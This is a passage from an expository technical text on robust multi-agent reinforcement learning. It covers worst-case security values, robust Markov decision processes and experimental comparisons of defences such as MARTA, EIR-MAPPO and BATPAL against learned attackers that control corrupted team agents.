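Mguni and colleagues prove that the game has a unique minimax value:

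$$v^*(s) = \min_{g} \max_{\pi} v(s \mid \pi, g) = \max_{\pi} \min_{g} v(s \mid \pi, g)$$

Here $v$ is the team's value, $\pi$ is the team's joint policy and $g$ is the Switcher's policy, and the Adversary always plays its best reply. The proof shows that each round of updates brings any two estimates of the value closer together, so repeated updates converge to a single value. The resulting policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium, where no agent can improve the team's reward by changing its response to the failures. The learning procedure also converges when the values fit in a table or the agents approximate them as a weighted sum of fixed features. Mguni and colleagues say that these guarantees don't extend directly to the deep neural networks used in their experiments.

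MARTA's agents don't prepare for incompatible worst cases, because they all share one reward and face one Switcher. But MARTA doesn't cover an attacker who controls two agents at once, and when $c$ is positive, it may underprepare the team for an attacker who controls the same agent throughout an episode without penalty. The update rule in the convergence theorem picks the team's best joint action, as if one player were choosing it. The team is then solving a single maximin problem, so requiring that no agent gains by deviating alone adds little.

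## Giving up on prediction and securing a guaranteed value

A team with one shared reward can drop the equilibrium condition and look for the policy with the highest worst-case value. The value this policy guarantees is the *security value*. Finding it doesn't require a theory of what the attacker wants or how it reasons.

A prediction helps the honest side only if it is right, and the attacker may gain by making it wrong. A guaranteed value avoids this weakness because it holds for every attack in the set the designer considers. To define that set, the designer still needs to know which actions the attacker controls and what it sees before choosing them. A small change in what the attacker sees can change both the guarantee and the policy that achieves it.

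### A known opponent with unknown payoffs

*VISER* takes this approach in games with two players. The victim knows its own payoffs but nothing about the exploiter's, while the exploiter knows both. The name is short for "victim is secure, exploiter best-responds". The earlier example of a choice between a cautious action (U) and a bold one (D), with numbers filled in, gives the victim these payoffs:

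| | Exploiter plays L | Exploiter plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Victim plays U | 1 | 2 |
| Victim plays D | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the exploiter earns a point for playing L, but the victim believes the exploiter earns it for playing R. The victim expects R and plays D, hoping for 3. The exploiter plays L, and the victim gets 0. Playing U would have guaranteed the victim at least 1, whatever the exploiter wanted.

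Write $A$ for the table of the victim's payoffs and $B$ for the exploiter's. If the victim plays its actions with probabilities $x$ and the exploiter plays with probabilities $y$, the victim's expected payoff is $x^\top A y$. The victim chooses any strategy in the set

$$X^* = \arg\max_{x} \min_{y} \; x^\top A y$$

These are its maximin strategies. A linear program finds one of them:

$$\max_{x,\,z} \; z \quad \text{such that} \quad z \le (x^\top A)_j \text{ for every exploiter action } j, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x \ge 0$$

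Here $z$ is the guaranteed payoff. Checking the exploiter's actions one at a time is enough, because the payoff against a random mixture is an average of the payoffs against each action and can't be below the lowest. In the example, if the victim plays U with probability $q$, the constraints are $z \le q$ against L and $z \le 3 - q$ against R. The best choice is $q = 1$, which gives $z = 1$, and the calculation doesn't use the exploiter's payoffs.

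The exploiter knows $A$, so it can compute $X^*$ too. If $X^*$ contains several strategies, though, it doesn't know which one the victim will pick, so it chooses the best reply to the whole set:

$$BR(X^*) = \arg\max_{y} \min_{x \in X^*} \; x^\top B y$$

In another of *VISER*'s examples, the victim has three actions, which pay it 10, 10 and −1 whatever the exploiter does. $X^*$ therefore contains every mixture of the first two actions and excludes the third. The exploiter's payoffs are:

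| | Exploiter plays L | Exploiter plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's first action | 20 | −1 |
| Victim's second action | 10 | −1 |
| Victim's third action | −1 | 0 |

The exploiter can rely on the victim to avoid the third action, so it plays L and guarantees itself at least 10. If it also had to guard against the third action, the most it could guarantee would be −1/12. Although $X^*$ can contain infinitely many strategies, as it does here, linear programming duality reduces the exploiter's problem to a single linear program.

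### Whether this is still a solution concept

A VISER solution is any pair with one strategy from $X^*$ and one from $BR(X^*)$. It need not be a Nash equilibrium. If the exploiter in the first example preferred R, the victim would play U and get 2, although it could get 3 by switching to D.

*VISER* instead justifies the concept by noting that a solution always exists and that each player can compute its own part without communicating with the other. A player who deviates from its part also lowers its own worst-case payoff, and this property replaces the Nash condition. When the two players' payoffs are exactly opposite, each gets its Nash equilibrium payoff.

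The victim can't do better by predicting the exploiter's reply to $X^*$, because that would require knowing $B$. In the first example, an exploiter will play L if it earns points only for L, and R if it earns points only for R. Since the victim knows nothing about $B$, it can't rule out either action.

Security applications usually use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker responds to it. A security system at Los Angeles airport uses strategies of this kind. To choose the best commitment, the defender has to predict the attacker's response, which requires knowing the attacker's payoffs. The victim in *VISER* in effect commits to the set $X^*$, which it can compute from its own payoffs.

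*VISER* assumes that both players maximise their worst-case payoff given what they know, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The victim's guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, because U earns at least 1 even if the exploiter is irrational or its motor is broken. The exploiter's guarantee does, because in the second example L loses a point if the victim unexpectedly plays its third action. An outside observer therefore needs the assumption to predict how the game will turn out.

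The assumption that players care only about the worst case is harder to defend. *VISER* justifies it by people's aversion to uncertainty and the unlimited losses a wrong guess can cause. The first reason hardly applies to robots, because their designer decides how cautious they should be. The second is stronger, but some designers will accept a slightly lower guarantee for a chance at a higher payoff. *VISER* allows for this by letting the victim use any strategy whose guarantee is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum. In the first example with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the victim may play D up to 20 percent of the time. Playing D 20 percent of the time lowers its guarantee from 1 to 0.8 and raises its expected payoff against R from 2 to 2.2.

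A maximin strategy also protects against the false information that McMahan and colleagues study. In their example, the deceived victim got a payoff of 0, while a victim who knew the attacker's true rewards got 1. A victim who ignores all information about those rewards tosses a coin to choose between up and down, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. An attacker who knows this still gains by playing left, with an expected payoff of 2.5, compared with 5 when the deception works and 0 when the victim knows the truth.

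McMahan and colleagues also consider intermediate degrees of trust. The victim assumes that the attacker's policy lies in some set and maximises its worst-case value over that set. A smaller set can give a higher guarantee, but the guarantee does not hold if the attacker's actual policy lies outside the set.

### Guarantees over many steps

In a Markov game with a finite horizon, the victim can use the same backward construction as for a Markov perfect equilibrium, with the linear program in place of the equilibrium of each state's one-shot game. At step $h$, the table of its payoffs in state $s$ is

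$$Q_h(s)[a_v, a_e] = r(s, a_v, a_e) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_v, a_e)\, V_{h+1}(s')$$

where $a_v$ and $a_e$ are the victim's and exploiter's actions, $r$ is the victim's reward and $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the payoff it can guarantee from state $s'$ onwards.

The victim can use the guaranteed value to decide how much a later state is worth when it doesn't know what the exploiter will do there. Suppose the U/D game is the last step of a longer game, and one step earlier the victim can either enter it or stop and take 1.5. A victim who expects R values the U/D game at 3 and enters, but one who wants a guarantee values it at 1 and stops.

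A state may have several maximin strategies, but they all guarantee the same value, so the exploiter can reproduce the victim's calculation without knowing which one the victim will pick. This requires a stronger common-knowledge assumption, namely that both players maximise their worst case in every state and at every step, including those that play never reaches. The victim solves one linear program for each state and step, so the calculation takes polynomial time. In *VISER*'s tests, games with well over a million payoff entries took under a minute to solve.

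### A hidden corrupted set under central control

*VISER* covers only two players, and the victim knows which of them is the opponent. Sun and Wang study a team whose central controller doesn't know which agents are corrupted. They call their model of hidden overwrites, described earlier, a *Byzantine team Markov decision process*. The controller plans a joint action $a$, and $u$ is the overwrite by a fixed set $T$ of corrupted agents. The team executes $a \oplus u$, which takes the honest agents' actions from $a$ and the corrupted agents' actions from $u$.

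Let $q$ be the attacker's rule for choosing overwrites, which may be random and may depend on the public history and the current plan. The worst-case value of a team policy $\pi$ is

$$W(\pi) = \inf_{q} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right]$$

and the security value is the highest worst-case value of any policy:

$$v^* = \sup_{\pi} W(\pi)$$

Both formulas depend on the set $T$, which determines which overwrites are possible, but not on the attacker's payoff. Sun and Wang define $v^*$ for the true set, so it is the most that a controller who knew $T$ could guarantee. A controller who doesn't know $T$ may be unable to guarantee that much. For example, a client who knows which of its two advisers is corrupted can guarantee 10 by following the other, but a client who doesn't know can guarantee only 6 in a single round.

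This difference disappears in the crate-lifting game with one corrupted robot, because the robots are interchangeable and the same plan is best whichever robot the attacker controls.

### Robust Markov decision processes

To compute the security value for a given $T$, Sun and Wang translate the problem into a robust Markov decision process, the one-player version of a robust Markov game. The transition probabilities can be any in a given set, which *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the uncertainty set, and the decision-maker looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst member of the set.

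How hard this is depends on the shape of the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that even deciding whether a given policy's worst-case return falls below some threshold can be NP-hard. The proof uses a network of cities in which the decision-maker has no choices and earns a reward only in the starting city. Nature sets the probabilities of moving between cities so that the traveller returns to the start as rarely as possible, under a constraint that links its choices in different cities. The lowest return possible would come from a tour that visits every other city exactly once before returning. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, and deciding that is a well-known hard problem.

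The difficulty comes from the links between nature's choices. If one unknown number governs what happens in two different states, the worst outcome may require a high value in one state and a low value in the other, but the number can't be both. The worst case for the whole process then differs from the combination of the worst cases in each state.

An s-rectangular set has no such links, because nature chooses independently in each state. A set is *(s,a)-rectangular* if nature can also choose separately for each action within a state. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that some optimal policy is then always deterministic, a result from 2005. With s-rectangularity alone, the decision-maker may need to randomise. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) credits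 this observation to Wiesemann and colleagues, who also showed how to compute an optimal randomised policy in polynomial time.

### From hidden overwrites to an uncertain environment

Suppose first that the attacker is an insider, who sees the current plan before choosing its overwrite. For a given corrupted set $T$, Sun and Wang's reduction works as follows.

1. Take a step $h$, a state $s$ and a planned action $a$. Each overwrite $u$ leads to a particular executed action, and hence to particular probabilities for the reward and the next state, written $P_h(\cdot \mid s, a \oplus u)$.
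2. The attacker can choose its overwrite at random, so it can also produce any weighted average of these distributions. The set of all such averages is

$$\Gamma_{h,s,a} = \text{conv}\left\{P_h(\cdot \mid s, a \oplus u) : u \in A_T\right\}$$

where $A_T$ contains every combination of actions available to the corrupted agents.

3. The controller never sees the overwrite. From its point of view, action $a$ has an outcome drawn from some unknown member of $\Gamma_{h,s,a}$, exactly as if nature had picked that member.
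4. Conversely, every member of $\Gamma_{h,s,a}$ is an average that some random overwrite produces. Nature therefore has the same options as the attacker, and the worst case is exact.
5. The attacker sees the plan and has no limit on how often it may interfere, so its response to one plan doesn't restrict its response to another. The model is therefore (s,a)-rectangular.

The security value then follows from a backward calculation that starts from $V_{H+1} = 0$:

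$$V_h(s) = \max_{a} \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_h + V_{h+1}(s') \mid s, a \oplus u\right]$$

In the three-player game, if the plan is SSS, the worst an insider can do is make the corrupted robot pick R, which gives a payoff of 5. If the plan has any honest robot picking R, the insider can always make exactly two robots pick R, which gives 0. The security value is therefore 5, and the controller guarantees it by always planning SSS.

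Randomising doesn't help, because the insider responds after the controller's choice is made. If the controller plans SSS with probability 10/11 and RRR with probability 1/11, its worst-case payoff is

$$\tfrac{10}{11} \cdot 5 + \tfrac{1}{11} \cdot 0 = \tfrac{50}{11} \approx 4.55$$

The worst case of a random plan is an average of the worst cases of the plans in it, so it can't be higher than the highest of them.

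Sun and Wang also prove that the controller gains nothing from remembering past steps. It can secure $v^*$ with a deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the step number. Against such a policy, the attacker gains nothing from memory or randomisation either.

An example from Grand-Clément shows why it matters whether nature can choose averages of its options. A decision-maker starts in a neutral state and moves to either a good state, worth 1, or a bad state, worth 0, before returning to the start. One action leads to the good state and the other to the bad one, and nature decides which is which once, at the beginning. The decision-maker can try an action at random, see where it leads, and reach the good state every time after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy earns 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy without memory. But if nature may also make both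 actions lead to each state with probability one-half, trying an action may reveal nothing, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37.

An attacker who controls a given set of agents can mix its overwrites in this way at every step, but it can't change the set during an episode. Memory therefore doesn't help a controller who knows $T$, though it did help the client who dropped adviser 1 after one bad recommendation.

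### When the attacker can't see the plan

A blind attacker doesn't see the plan drawn at the current step, so it has to use the same overwrite, or the same random mixture of overwrites, against every plan the controller might have drawn.

Suppose the corrupted robot picks S with probability $\lambda$. Then SSS yields $5 + \lambda$ on average and RRR yields $10(1 - \lambda)$. To hold SSS down to 5, the attacker must set $\lambda = 0, but RRR then yields 10. To hold RRR down to 0, it must set $\lambda = 1$, but SSS then yields 6. An insider could choose its action in response to the plan, holding SSS down to 5 and RRR down to 0.

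This link between the outcomes of different plans means that the model is no longer (s,a)-rectangular. It is still s-rectangular, because the attacker's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. In the backward calculation, the controller now chooses probabilities $p$ over plans, and the attacker's minimum applies to the average over all of them:

$$V_h(s) = \max_{p} \min_{u} \sum_{a} p(a)\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_h + V_{h+1}(s') \mid s, a \oplus u\right]$$

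In the crate-lifting game, the controller does best with the mixture of SSS and RRR found earlier, which guarantees $60/11$, or about 5.45. A blind attacker can hold the controller to this amount by setting $\lambda = 5/11$. The mixture is therefore better than SSS against a blind attacker by about 0.45, the same margin by which it was worse against an insider.

Randomising can matter much more than this. Sun and Wang give a one-step example in which one honest and one corrupted agent each choose 0 or 1, and the team gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The honest agent can guarantee 1/2 against a blind attacker by tossing a coin, while any predictable choice guarantees only 0. No strategy guarantees more than 0 against an insider.

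A designer who relies on the attacker being blind has to be careful about what a corrupted agent learns from its own instructions. In the random plan for the crate, all three robots always get the same instruction, so a corrupted robot that reads its own knows the whole plan, and the attacker becomes an insider. In Sun and Wang's model, a blind attacker doesn't even see the corrupted agents' planned actions.

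Sending the robots different instructions doesn't solve the problem if the controller doesn't know which one is corrupted. Suppose the attacker picks a robot at random before play, and the corrupted robot chooses R when told S and tosses a coin when told R. SSS, RRR and any plan with two Rs then have an average payoff of 5, while a plan with one R averages less than 2. No mix of these plans can guarantee more than 5, which the controller can already get from SSS. Randomising could help only if the controller hid each robot's instruction from the attacker until the attacker had committed to an action.

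### Equilibrium with an imaginary opponent

Security values don't dispense with Nash equilibrium completely. Grand-Clément shows that if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, closed, and contains every average of its members, then

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P} R(\pi, P) = \min_{P} \max_{\pi} R(\pi, P)$$

where $R(\pi, P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $P$. This is equivalent to the existence of a policy and a set of transition probabilities that are best responses to each other. In other words, the decision-maker and nature have a Nash equilibrium.

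The reduction turns a game with unknown players and an unknown attacker payoff into a two-player game with opposite payoffs, where equilibrium strategies are the same as maximin strategies. Nature is modeled as hostile only to find the worst case, without assuming that the real attacker is hostile in the same way. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker's aim, provided the model includes every attack it could carry out.

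### Where a guarantee is not enough

The reduction works for a team with one shared reward, but it does not provide a way to settle conflicts between honest players. In the example of the two fields and the valve, a controller who minimises the owners' total loss builds neither the wall nor the tank, and either owner may have good reason to reject that plan. If the owners make their own decisions, each has to predict what the other will do, so some kind of equilibrium is needed again.

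The result also depends on the controller, which can guarantee 5 in the crate-lifting game because it tells every honest robot to pick S. A robot that can't count on its honest teammate to do the same can guarantee only 3.33. Against a blind attacker, the controller's higher guarantee of 5.45 depends on coordinating the honest robots' random choices. If they have to randomise independently, the best they can guarantee is 5. The controller is also another target for an attacker, and the model has no protection against an attacker who takes it over.

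A guaranteed value can also be far below what the team could have achieved. If the attacker takes over a robot only to spy through its camera and lets it follow every instruction, SSS yields 6, while RRR would yield 10. The controller can't exploit the attacker's harmless aim without predicting it.

In some games, the security value doesn't help the controller choose. If an insider controls two of the three robots, it can make exactly two robots pick R whatever the honest one does, so every plan has a worst-case payoff of 0. RRR and SSS are equally good by this standard, although RRR yields 10 and SSS yields 6 if the attacker leaves the robots alone. To choose between them, the designer has to consider which attacks are likely.

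## What caution costs: the experimental evidence

In the crate game, preparing for one corrupted robot reduces the team's payoff from 10 to 6 if all three robots are honest. Supporters of worst-case training accept losses like this in return for a guarantee. Supporters of using a prior think a team can avoid most of the loss by working out during play whether it is under attack.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a cautious policy earns $L$ less than an ordinary one when nobody attacks and $G$ more when somebody does. It then does better on average if the probability of an attack is above

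$$\frac{L}{L+G}$$

If the attacker in the crate game always picks S, then $L = 4$ and $G = 6$, which gives the threshold of 0.4 found earlier. The experiments in effect estimate $L$ and $G$ for larger games, where nobody can calculate them by hand.

If worst-case training works, its teams should have the highest score against the most harmful attack, whatever the attacker wants. If training with a prior works, its teams should match ordinary teams when nobody attacks and beat worst-case teams against mild attacks, but they may do badly against an attack the prior left out. Mguni and colleagues take a position between these, arguing that training with random or constant failures can make a team overly cautious, and that fewer, better-chosen failures would make it reliable with less loss of performance.

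### The value of a belief about who is corrupted

Li and colleagues ran an early test of the Bayesian approach. Their method, EIR-MAPPO, adds a belief about who is corrupted to MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for training cooperative teams. They used three environments, with one corrupted agent in each:

- a small repeated matrix game, which rewards two agents for matching actions in some states and for different actions in others;
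- Level-Based Foraging, where four agents collect food that they often can't pick up alone;
- a StarCraft II battle between four marines on the team's side and three enemies.

Li and colleagues mainly compared EIR-MAPPO with a version of it without the belief. They also tested plain MAPPO, three other methods and an ideal team that knows who is corrupted. For the main attack, they froze each team's policy and trained a new attacker to minimise that team's reward.

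Under this attack, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward attainable in the matrix game (50), foraging (1.0) and StarCraft (20), and matched the team that knew who was corrupted. Without an attack, it scored about as well as plain MAPPO. Li and colleagues also tested randomly acting agents, distorted observations, and attackers trained against other teams. Averaged over all these conditions, EIR-MAPPO beat the baselines by 5.81 percent in the matrix game, 5.88 percent in foraging and 25.45 percent in StarCraft.

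The StarCraft battles show how a belief can help. In one battle, two half-healthy marines on the team without a belief saw the corrupted marine advance, took it for an ally coming to help, and retreated. Their retreat exposed a weaker teammate, which the enemy killed at once. On EIR-MAPPO's team, weak marines also retreated, but a healthy one moved forward to shield them, and the team concentrated its fire on one enemy at a time.

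Both versions trained against attackers who minimise the team's reward, so the comparison doesn't test a prior over objectives. The StarCraft battle also favours a team that can identify the corrupted marine, because ignoring it leaves an even fight of three against three. A belief about who is corrupted helps less when the team needs the corrupted agent, as when a crate takes all three robots to lift.

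### Scores with and without an attack

*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* provides a broader comparison. Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL, their method with a prior over severity bands, using four bands in four environments: foraging with five agents, the Spread task with three, and two StarCraft battles, 2s3z with five and MMM with ten. The attacker again controlled one agent.

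The experiments compared BATPAL with plain MAPPO, EIR-MAPPO and two other robust methods, Gen-Maxmin and RAP. Gen-Maxmin trains against an attacker that acts maliciously on a random half of the steps and cooperates on the rest. RAP trains against a population of attackers that all try to minimise the team's reward.

Each team faced ten attackers. Four came from BATPAL's own training, one for each severity band, and three came from the training of the other robust methods. The remaining three were new to every team: ACT minimises the team's reward, while DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to behave normally enough to avoid detection. In this table, the first number in each cell is the score without an attack and the second is the lowest score against any of the ten attackers:

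| Environment | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 1.00 / 0.26 | 0.59 / 0.00 | 0.79 / 0.03 | 0.71 / 0.15 | 0.97 / 0.00 |
| Spread | 1.00 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.47 | 0.94 / 0.47 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.53 |
| StarCraft 2s3z | 0.98 / 0.38 | 0.96 / 0.07 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.08 | 0.96 / 0.00 |
| StarCraft MMM | 1.00 / 0.78 | 0.98 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.74 | 1.00 / 0.37 |

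The StarCraft scores are win rates. The other scores are rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes some differences look larger than they are. In foraging, for example, the original rewards range from 0.40 to 0.74, so MAPPO's 0.97 and EIR-MAPPO's 0.59 correspond to original rewards of about 0.73 and 0.60.

Caution lowered win rates only slightly in StarCraft, where the robust methods won at most two percentage points less often than MAPPO when there was no attack. On the 2s3z map, RAP won two points less often than MAPPO without an attack, but it won 20 percent of battles against the ACT attack, while MAPPO won none. By the formula above, RAP wins more often on average than MAPPO if the probability of that attack is above about 9 percent.

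The loss from caution was much larger in foraging, where Gen-Maxmin scored 0.18 less than MAPPO without an attack and only 0.12 more against the attacker from BATPAL's most severe band. Caution therefore raises the expected score only if that attack has a probability above 60 percent. Gen-Maxmin and MAPPO scored the same against ACT. In Spread, RAP did worse than MAPPO both with and without an attack.

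BATPAL avoided the loss in all four environments, as supporters of a prior would predict. Its belief was part of the reason. When Kazari and Dán trained a version without the belief, the score in Spread without an attack fell from 1.00 to 0.81. In 2s3z, the win rate without an attack fell only from 98 to 96 percent, but the win rate against ACT fell from 72 to 33 percent.

The table doesn't compare Bayesian training with worst-case training in general, though. EIR-MAPPO already uses a belief about who is corrupted, and Kazari and Dán describe it as a special case of BATPAL with a single adversarial type, so comparing these two mainly shows the value of adding severity bands. Gen-Maxmin and RAP are closer to pure worst-case training, but Kazari and Dán had to adapt them to larger teams, since Gen-Maxmin was designed for two agents and RAP for one.

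The performance lost to caution also varies with the task and the quality of training. Li and colleagues found no clear loss for EIR-MAPPO in foraging with four agents and three food items, whereas Kazari and Dán found a large one with five agents and ten food items. Part of the difference may come from hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate.

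*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic lights and power grids. In half of the tasks, hyperparameters affected the results more than the choice among three standard algorithms did. Choosing the best hyperparameters for each task raised performance by 52.60 percent without disturbances and by 34.78 percent under them, and improved the teams' ability to recover afterwards by 60.34 percent.

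These gains show that many trained teams are poorly trained enough to improve in both robustness and ordinary performance. The trade-off arises between policies that are already as good as possible, such as RRR and SSS in the crate game. A robust method that loses reward without an attack may therefore just need better settings. Li, Mao and colleagues also found that teams with better ordinary performance tended to cope better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Better ordinary training may be enough against mild faults, while severe attacks require a dedicated defence.

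Caution also lengthens training. Kazari and Dán report that training BATPAL took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as training plain MAPPO to convergence. The other robust methods took 2.0 to 3.9 times as long.

### Objectives that no team has trained against

DYN-1 and DYN-2 are the closest test of an unfamiliar objective. Both attackers weigh the harm they do against the risk of detection, and DYN-2 puts more weight on appearing normal. None of the teams met this objective in training. The last column gives the results of a team that knew which attack it faced and had trained against it:

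| Environment | Attacker | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO | Informed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | DYN-1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Foraging | DYN-2 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Spread | DYN-1 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Spread | DYN-2 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| StarCraft 2s3z | DYN-1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
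| StarCraft 2s3z | DYN-2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| StarCraft MMM | DYN-1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| StarCraft MMM | DYN-2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.96 |

BATPAL did best in seven of the eight rows, excluding the informed team. In Spread, plain MAPPO beat the other three robust methods against both attackers, so preparing for the most harmful attack was worse than not preparing. In StarCraft, however, all the robust methods beat MAPPO.

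Kazari and Dán claim "almost no-regret performance" against various unseen attacks. That fits the result against DYN-2 in Spread, where BATPAL scored 0.72 and the informed team 0.73, but against DYN-1 in 2s3z, BATPAL won 31 percentage points less often than the informed team. BATPAL beat the informed team against DYN-2 in foraging, so the informed team isn't a true upper limit.

BATPAL's advantage also depends on the number of severity bands. With three bands instead of four, its win rate in 2s3z fell from 72 to 16 percent against ACT, from 52 to 23 percent against DYN-1 and from 71 to 55 percent against DYN-2. All three were below EIR-MAPPO's win rates of 35, 27 and 56 percent. With five bands, BATPAL's win rates were slightly higher than with four. The number of bands mattered much less in Spread and MMM, but an operator who doesn't know what attack to expect can't use the test results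 to choose it.

Training against varied attackers isn't enough by itself. Kazari and Dán also trained a team against four fixed attackers that each balanced harm and concealment differently. The team won only 14 percent of its games against DYN-1 in 2s3z, even though DYN-1 pursued the same general kind of objective as those four attackers. BATPAL's attackers keep adapting to the team during training, which may explain part of BATPAL's advantage.

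The tests cover only a small part of the continuum of objectives in Kazari and Dán's model. ACT's objective is to do harm, and the two DYN attackers' objective is to do harm without being detected. Another attacker might aim to make a particular teammate fail, or pursue a goal that affects the team's reward only by accident. Results against DYN-1 and DYN-2 provide little evidence of how a team would respond to such an attacker.

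### Faults that move and attacks on several agents

Mguni and colleagues studied another kind of mismatch, in which the corrupted agent changes during an episode. They added MARTA, their method of training a team against selected failures, to the standard algorithms QMIX and VDN. They tested it on a traffic junction with four or six agents, foraging and pursuit tasks with four agents each, and StarCraft battles with three, five or eight agents. At most one agent malfunctioned at any step, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.6.

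MARTA improved the average final return under faults in every environment. With QMIX, it raised the return from 0.65 to 0.94 in foraging, from 395 to 480 in pursuit, and from −54.2 to −48.2 at the traffic junction. The largest relative gain was 116.7 percent, in the three-agent StarCraft battle with VDN, where the return rose from 2.57 to 5.57. But there were only three training runs, and the standard deviation of the original return was 3.14, larger than the return.

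The choice of base algorithm could matter as much as MARTA. In foraging, VDN without MARTA also scored 0.94, even though its agents malfunctioned twice as often as QMIX's. Adding MARTA raised VDN's score only to 0.97. All these returns come from teams with malfunctioning agents, so they don't show how much MARTA reduces reward when every agent works.

Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with EIR-MAPPO. When the same agent was at risk throughout and the faults in testing matched those in training, the two methods performed about equally well. When any agent could malfunction at any step, MARTA did better in all four environments. It had fewer collisions at the traffic junction and fewer failures in foraging, and its teams coordinated better in pursuit and StarCraft.

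This result shows the danger of a wrong assumption about who is corrupted. EIR-MAPPO assumes that the corrupted agent stays the same throughout an episode, so evidence about past faults can mislead it when the fault moves. MARTA has an advantage here because its training includes faults that move between agents. An attacker who controls one agent throughout and hides for most of the episode would be a fairer test of the opposite case.

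Changing the number of corrupted agents also weakened the results. In MMM, Kazari and Dán trained teams for an attack on three of the ten agents, then tested them with two or three corrupted. With two, BATPAL won 44 percent of battles against DYN-1, compared with 16 percent for Gen-Maxmin and 27 percent for RAP. With three, it won 10 percent and the others won none. No team won any battles when ACT controlled three agents. Kazari and Dán left out EIR-MAPPO because it assumes only one corrupted agent, although testing it would show what happens when the bound $k$ is too low.

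A related mismatch greatly weakened ROMANCE, a defence designed for attackers who can manipulate only a limited number of actions. Kazari and Dán tested its published models in 2s3z against attackers with no such limit. ROMANCE won 97 percent of battles without an attack, 23 percent against the mildest attacker and at most 8 percent against the others. Kazari and Dán say the comparison isn't fair to ROMANCE, but it shows how little a defence may help once an attacker exceeds the assumed limit.

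Li, Mao and colleagues found a similar problem in a much larger set of experiments. A team that withstood small disturbances to every agent could still fail when one agent suffered a larger one, and robustness to wrong actions didn't imply robustness to false observations. Their attacks on actions were also fairly weak, and an attacker with full control could do much more harm. When they disturbed a single agent's actions, the agent followed the attacker 20 percent of the time and its own policy otherwise.

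Nika and colleagues tested ART, which allows for up to $k$ corrupted agents, in both cooperative and mixed cooperative-competitive environments, and report that it made agents more resilient. The mixed environments are important because the honest agents in the other experiments share one reward. Those experiments can't show how much reward honest players give up by being cautious when their interests also conflict, which is when a worst-case equilibrium is most useful.

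### What a learned attacker can show

Most of these results depend on attackers that are themselves products of training. If $T$ is the set of attacks that researchers try against a policy $\pi$, and $W(\pi)$ is its worst-case value over all possible attacks, then

$$\min_{\rho \in T} V^{\pi,\rho} \ge W(\pi)$$

A policy's score against a learned attacker is therefore only an upper bound on its true worst-case value. A low score is enough to show that the policy is weak, but a policy may score high only because nobody has found the right attack.

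In 2s3z, Gen-Maxmin won 64 percent of battles against the attacker from its own training and none against an attacker from BATPAL's third severity band. RAP won 58 percent against its own attacker but 8 percent against BATPAL's most severe one. If each method had been tested only against its own attacker, both would have looked far more robust than they are. Kazari and Dán suggest that the attacker in adversarial training often settles on a strategy that small changes can't improve, even though a very different one would do more harm.

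This also explains how BATPAL could have the highest minimum score in all four main environments. By definition, no policy can have a higher worst-case value than a maximin policy. Either the methods that aim for a maximin policy didn't find one, or none of the ten attackers used the most harmful attack on BATPAL, or both. The results compare training methods and don't refute the argument for maximin policies.

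Across the seven attackers tested in 11m, an eleven-agent StarCraft battle, BATPAL's lowest win rate was 29 percent, against the attacker from EIR-MAPPO's training. The lowest rates for EIR-MAPPO and RAP were 39 and 40 percent. A supporter of worst-case training would expect this pattern, since a prior can lead a team to accept a bad result against one attack in exchange for better results against others. But BATPAL's training also aims at the worst attack within each band, so the low score may instead come from a harmful strategy that the training missed.

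BATPAL's results against the other methods' own attackers were mixed as well. It scored higher in seven of the twelve such comparisons in the main results, although Kazari and Dán say that it "almost always outperforms" the robust baselines against the attacks those baselines trained on. Gen-Maxmin beat BATPAL against Gen-Maxmin's own attacker in three of the four environments. A defence designed for the right attack can still beat a more general one, so any ranking depends on which attacks are tested.

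Averaging over the corrupted agents hides another part of the worst case. Kazari and Dán run 50 episodes with each agent as the victim and report the average over all episodes. In a five-agent team, an average win rate of 72 percent could mean that the team wins 72 percent of episodes whichever agent is corrupted, or that it wins 90 percent when any one of four agents is corrupted and none when the fifth is. An attacker who can choose its victim would pick the fifth. The average is the right measure if a random fault is equally likely to affect any agent, but it is a poor measure of what the team can guarantee against a deliberate attacker.

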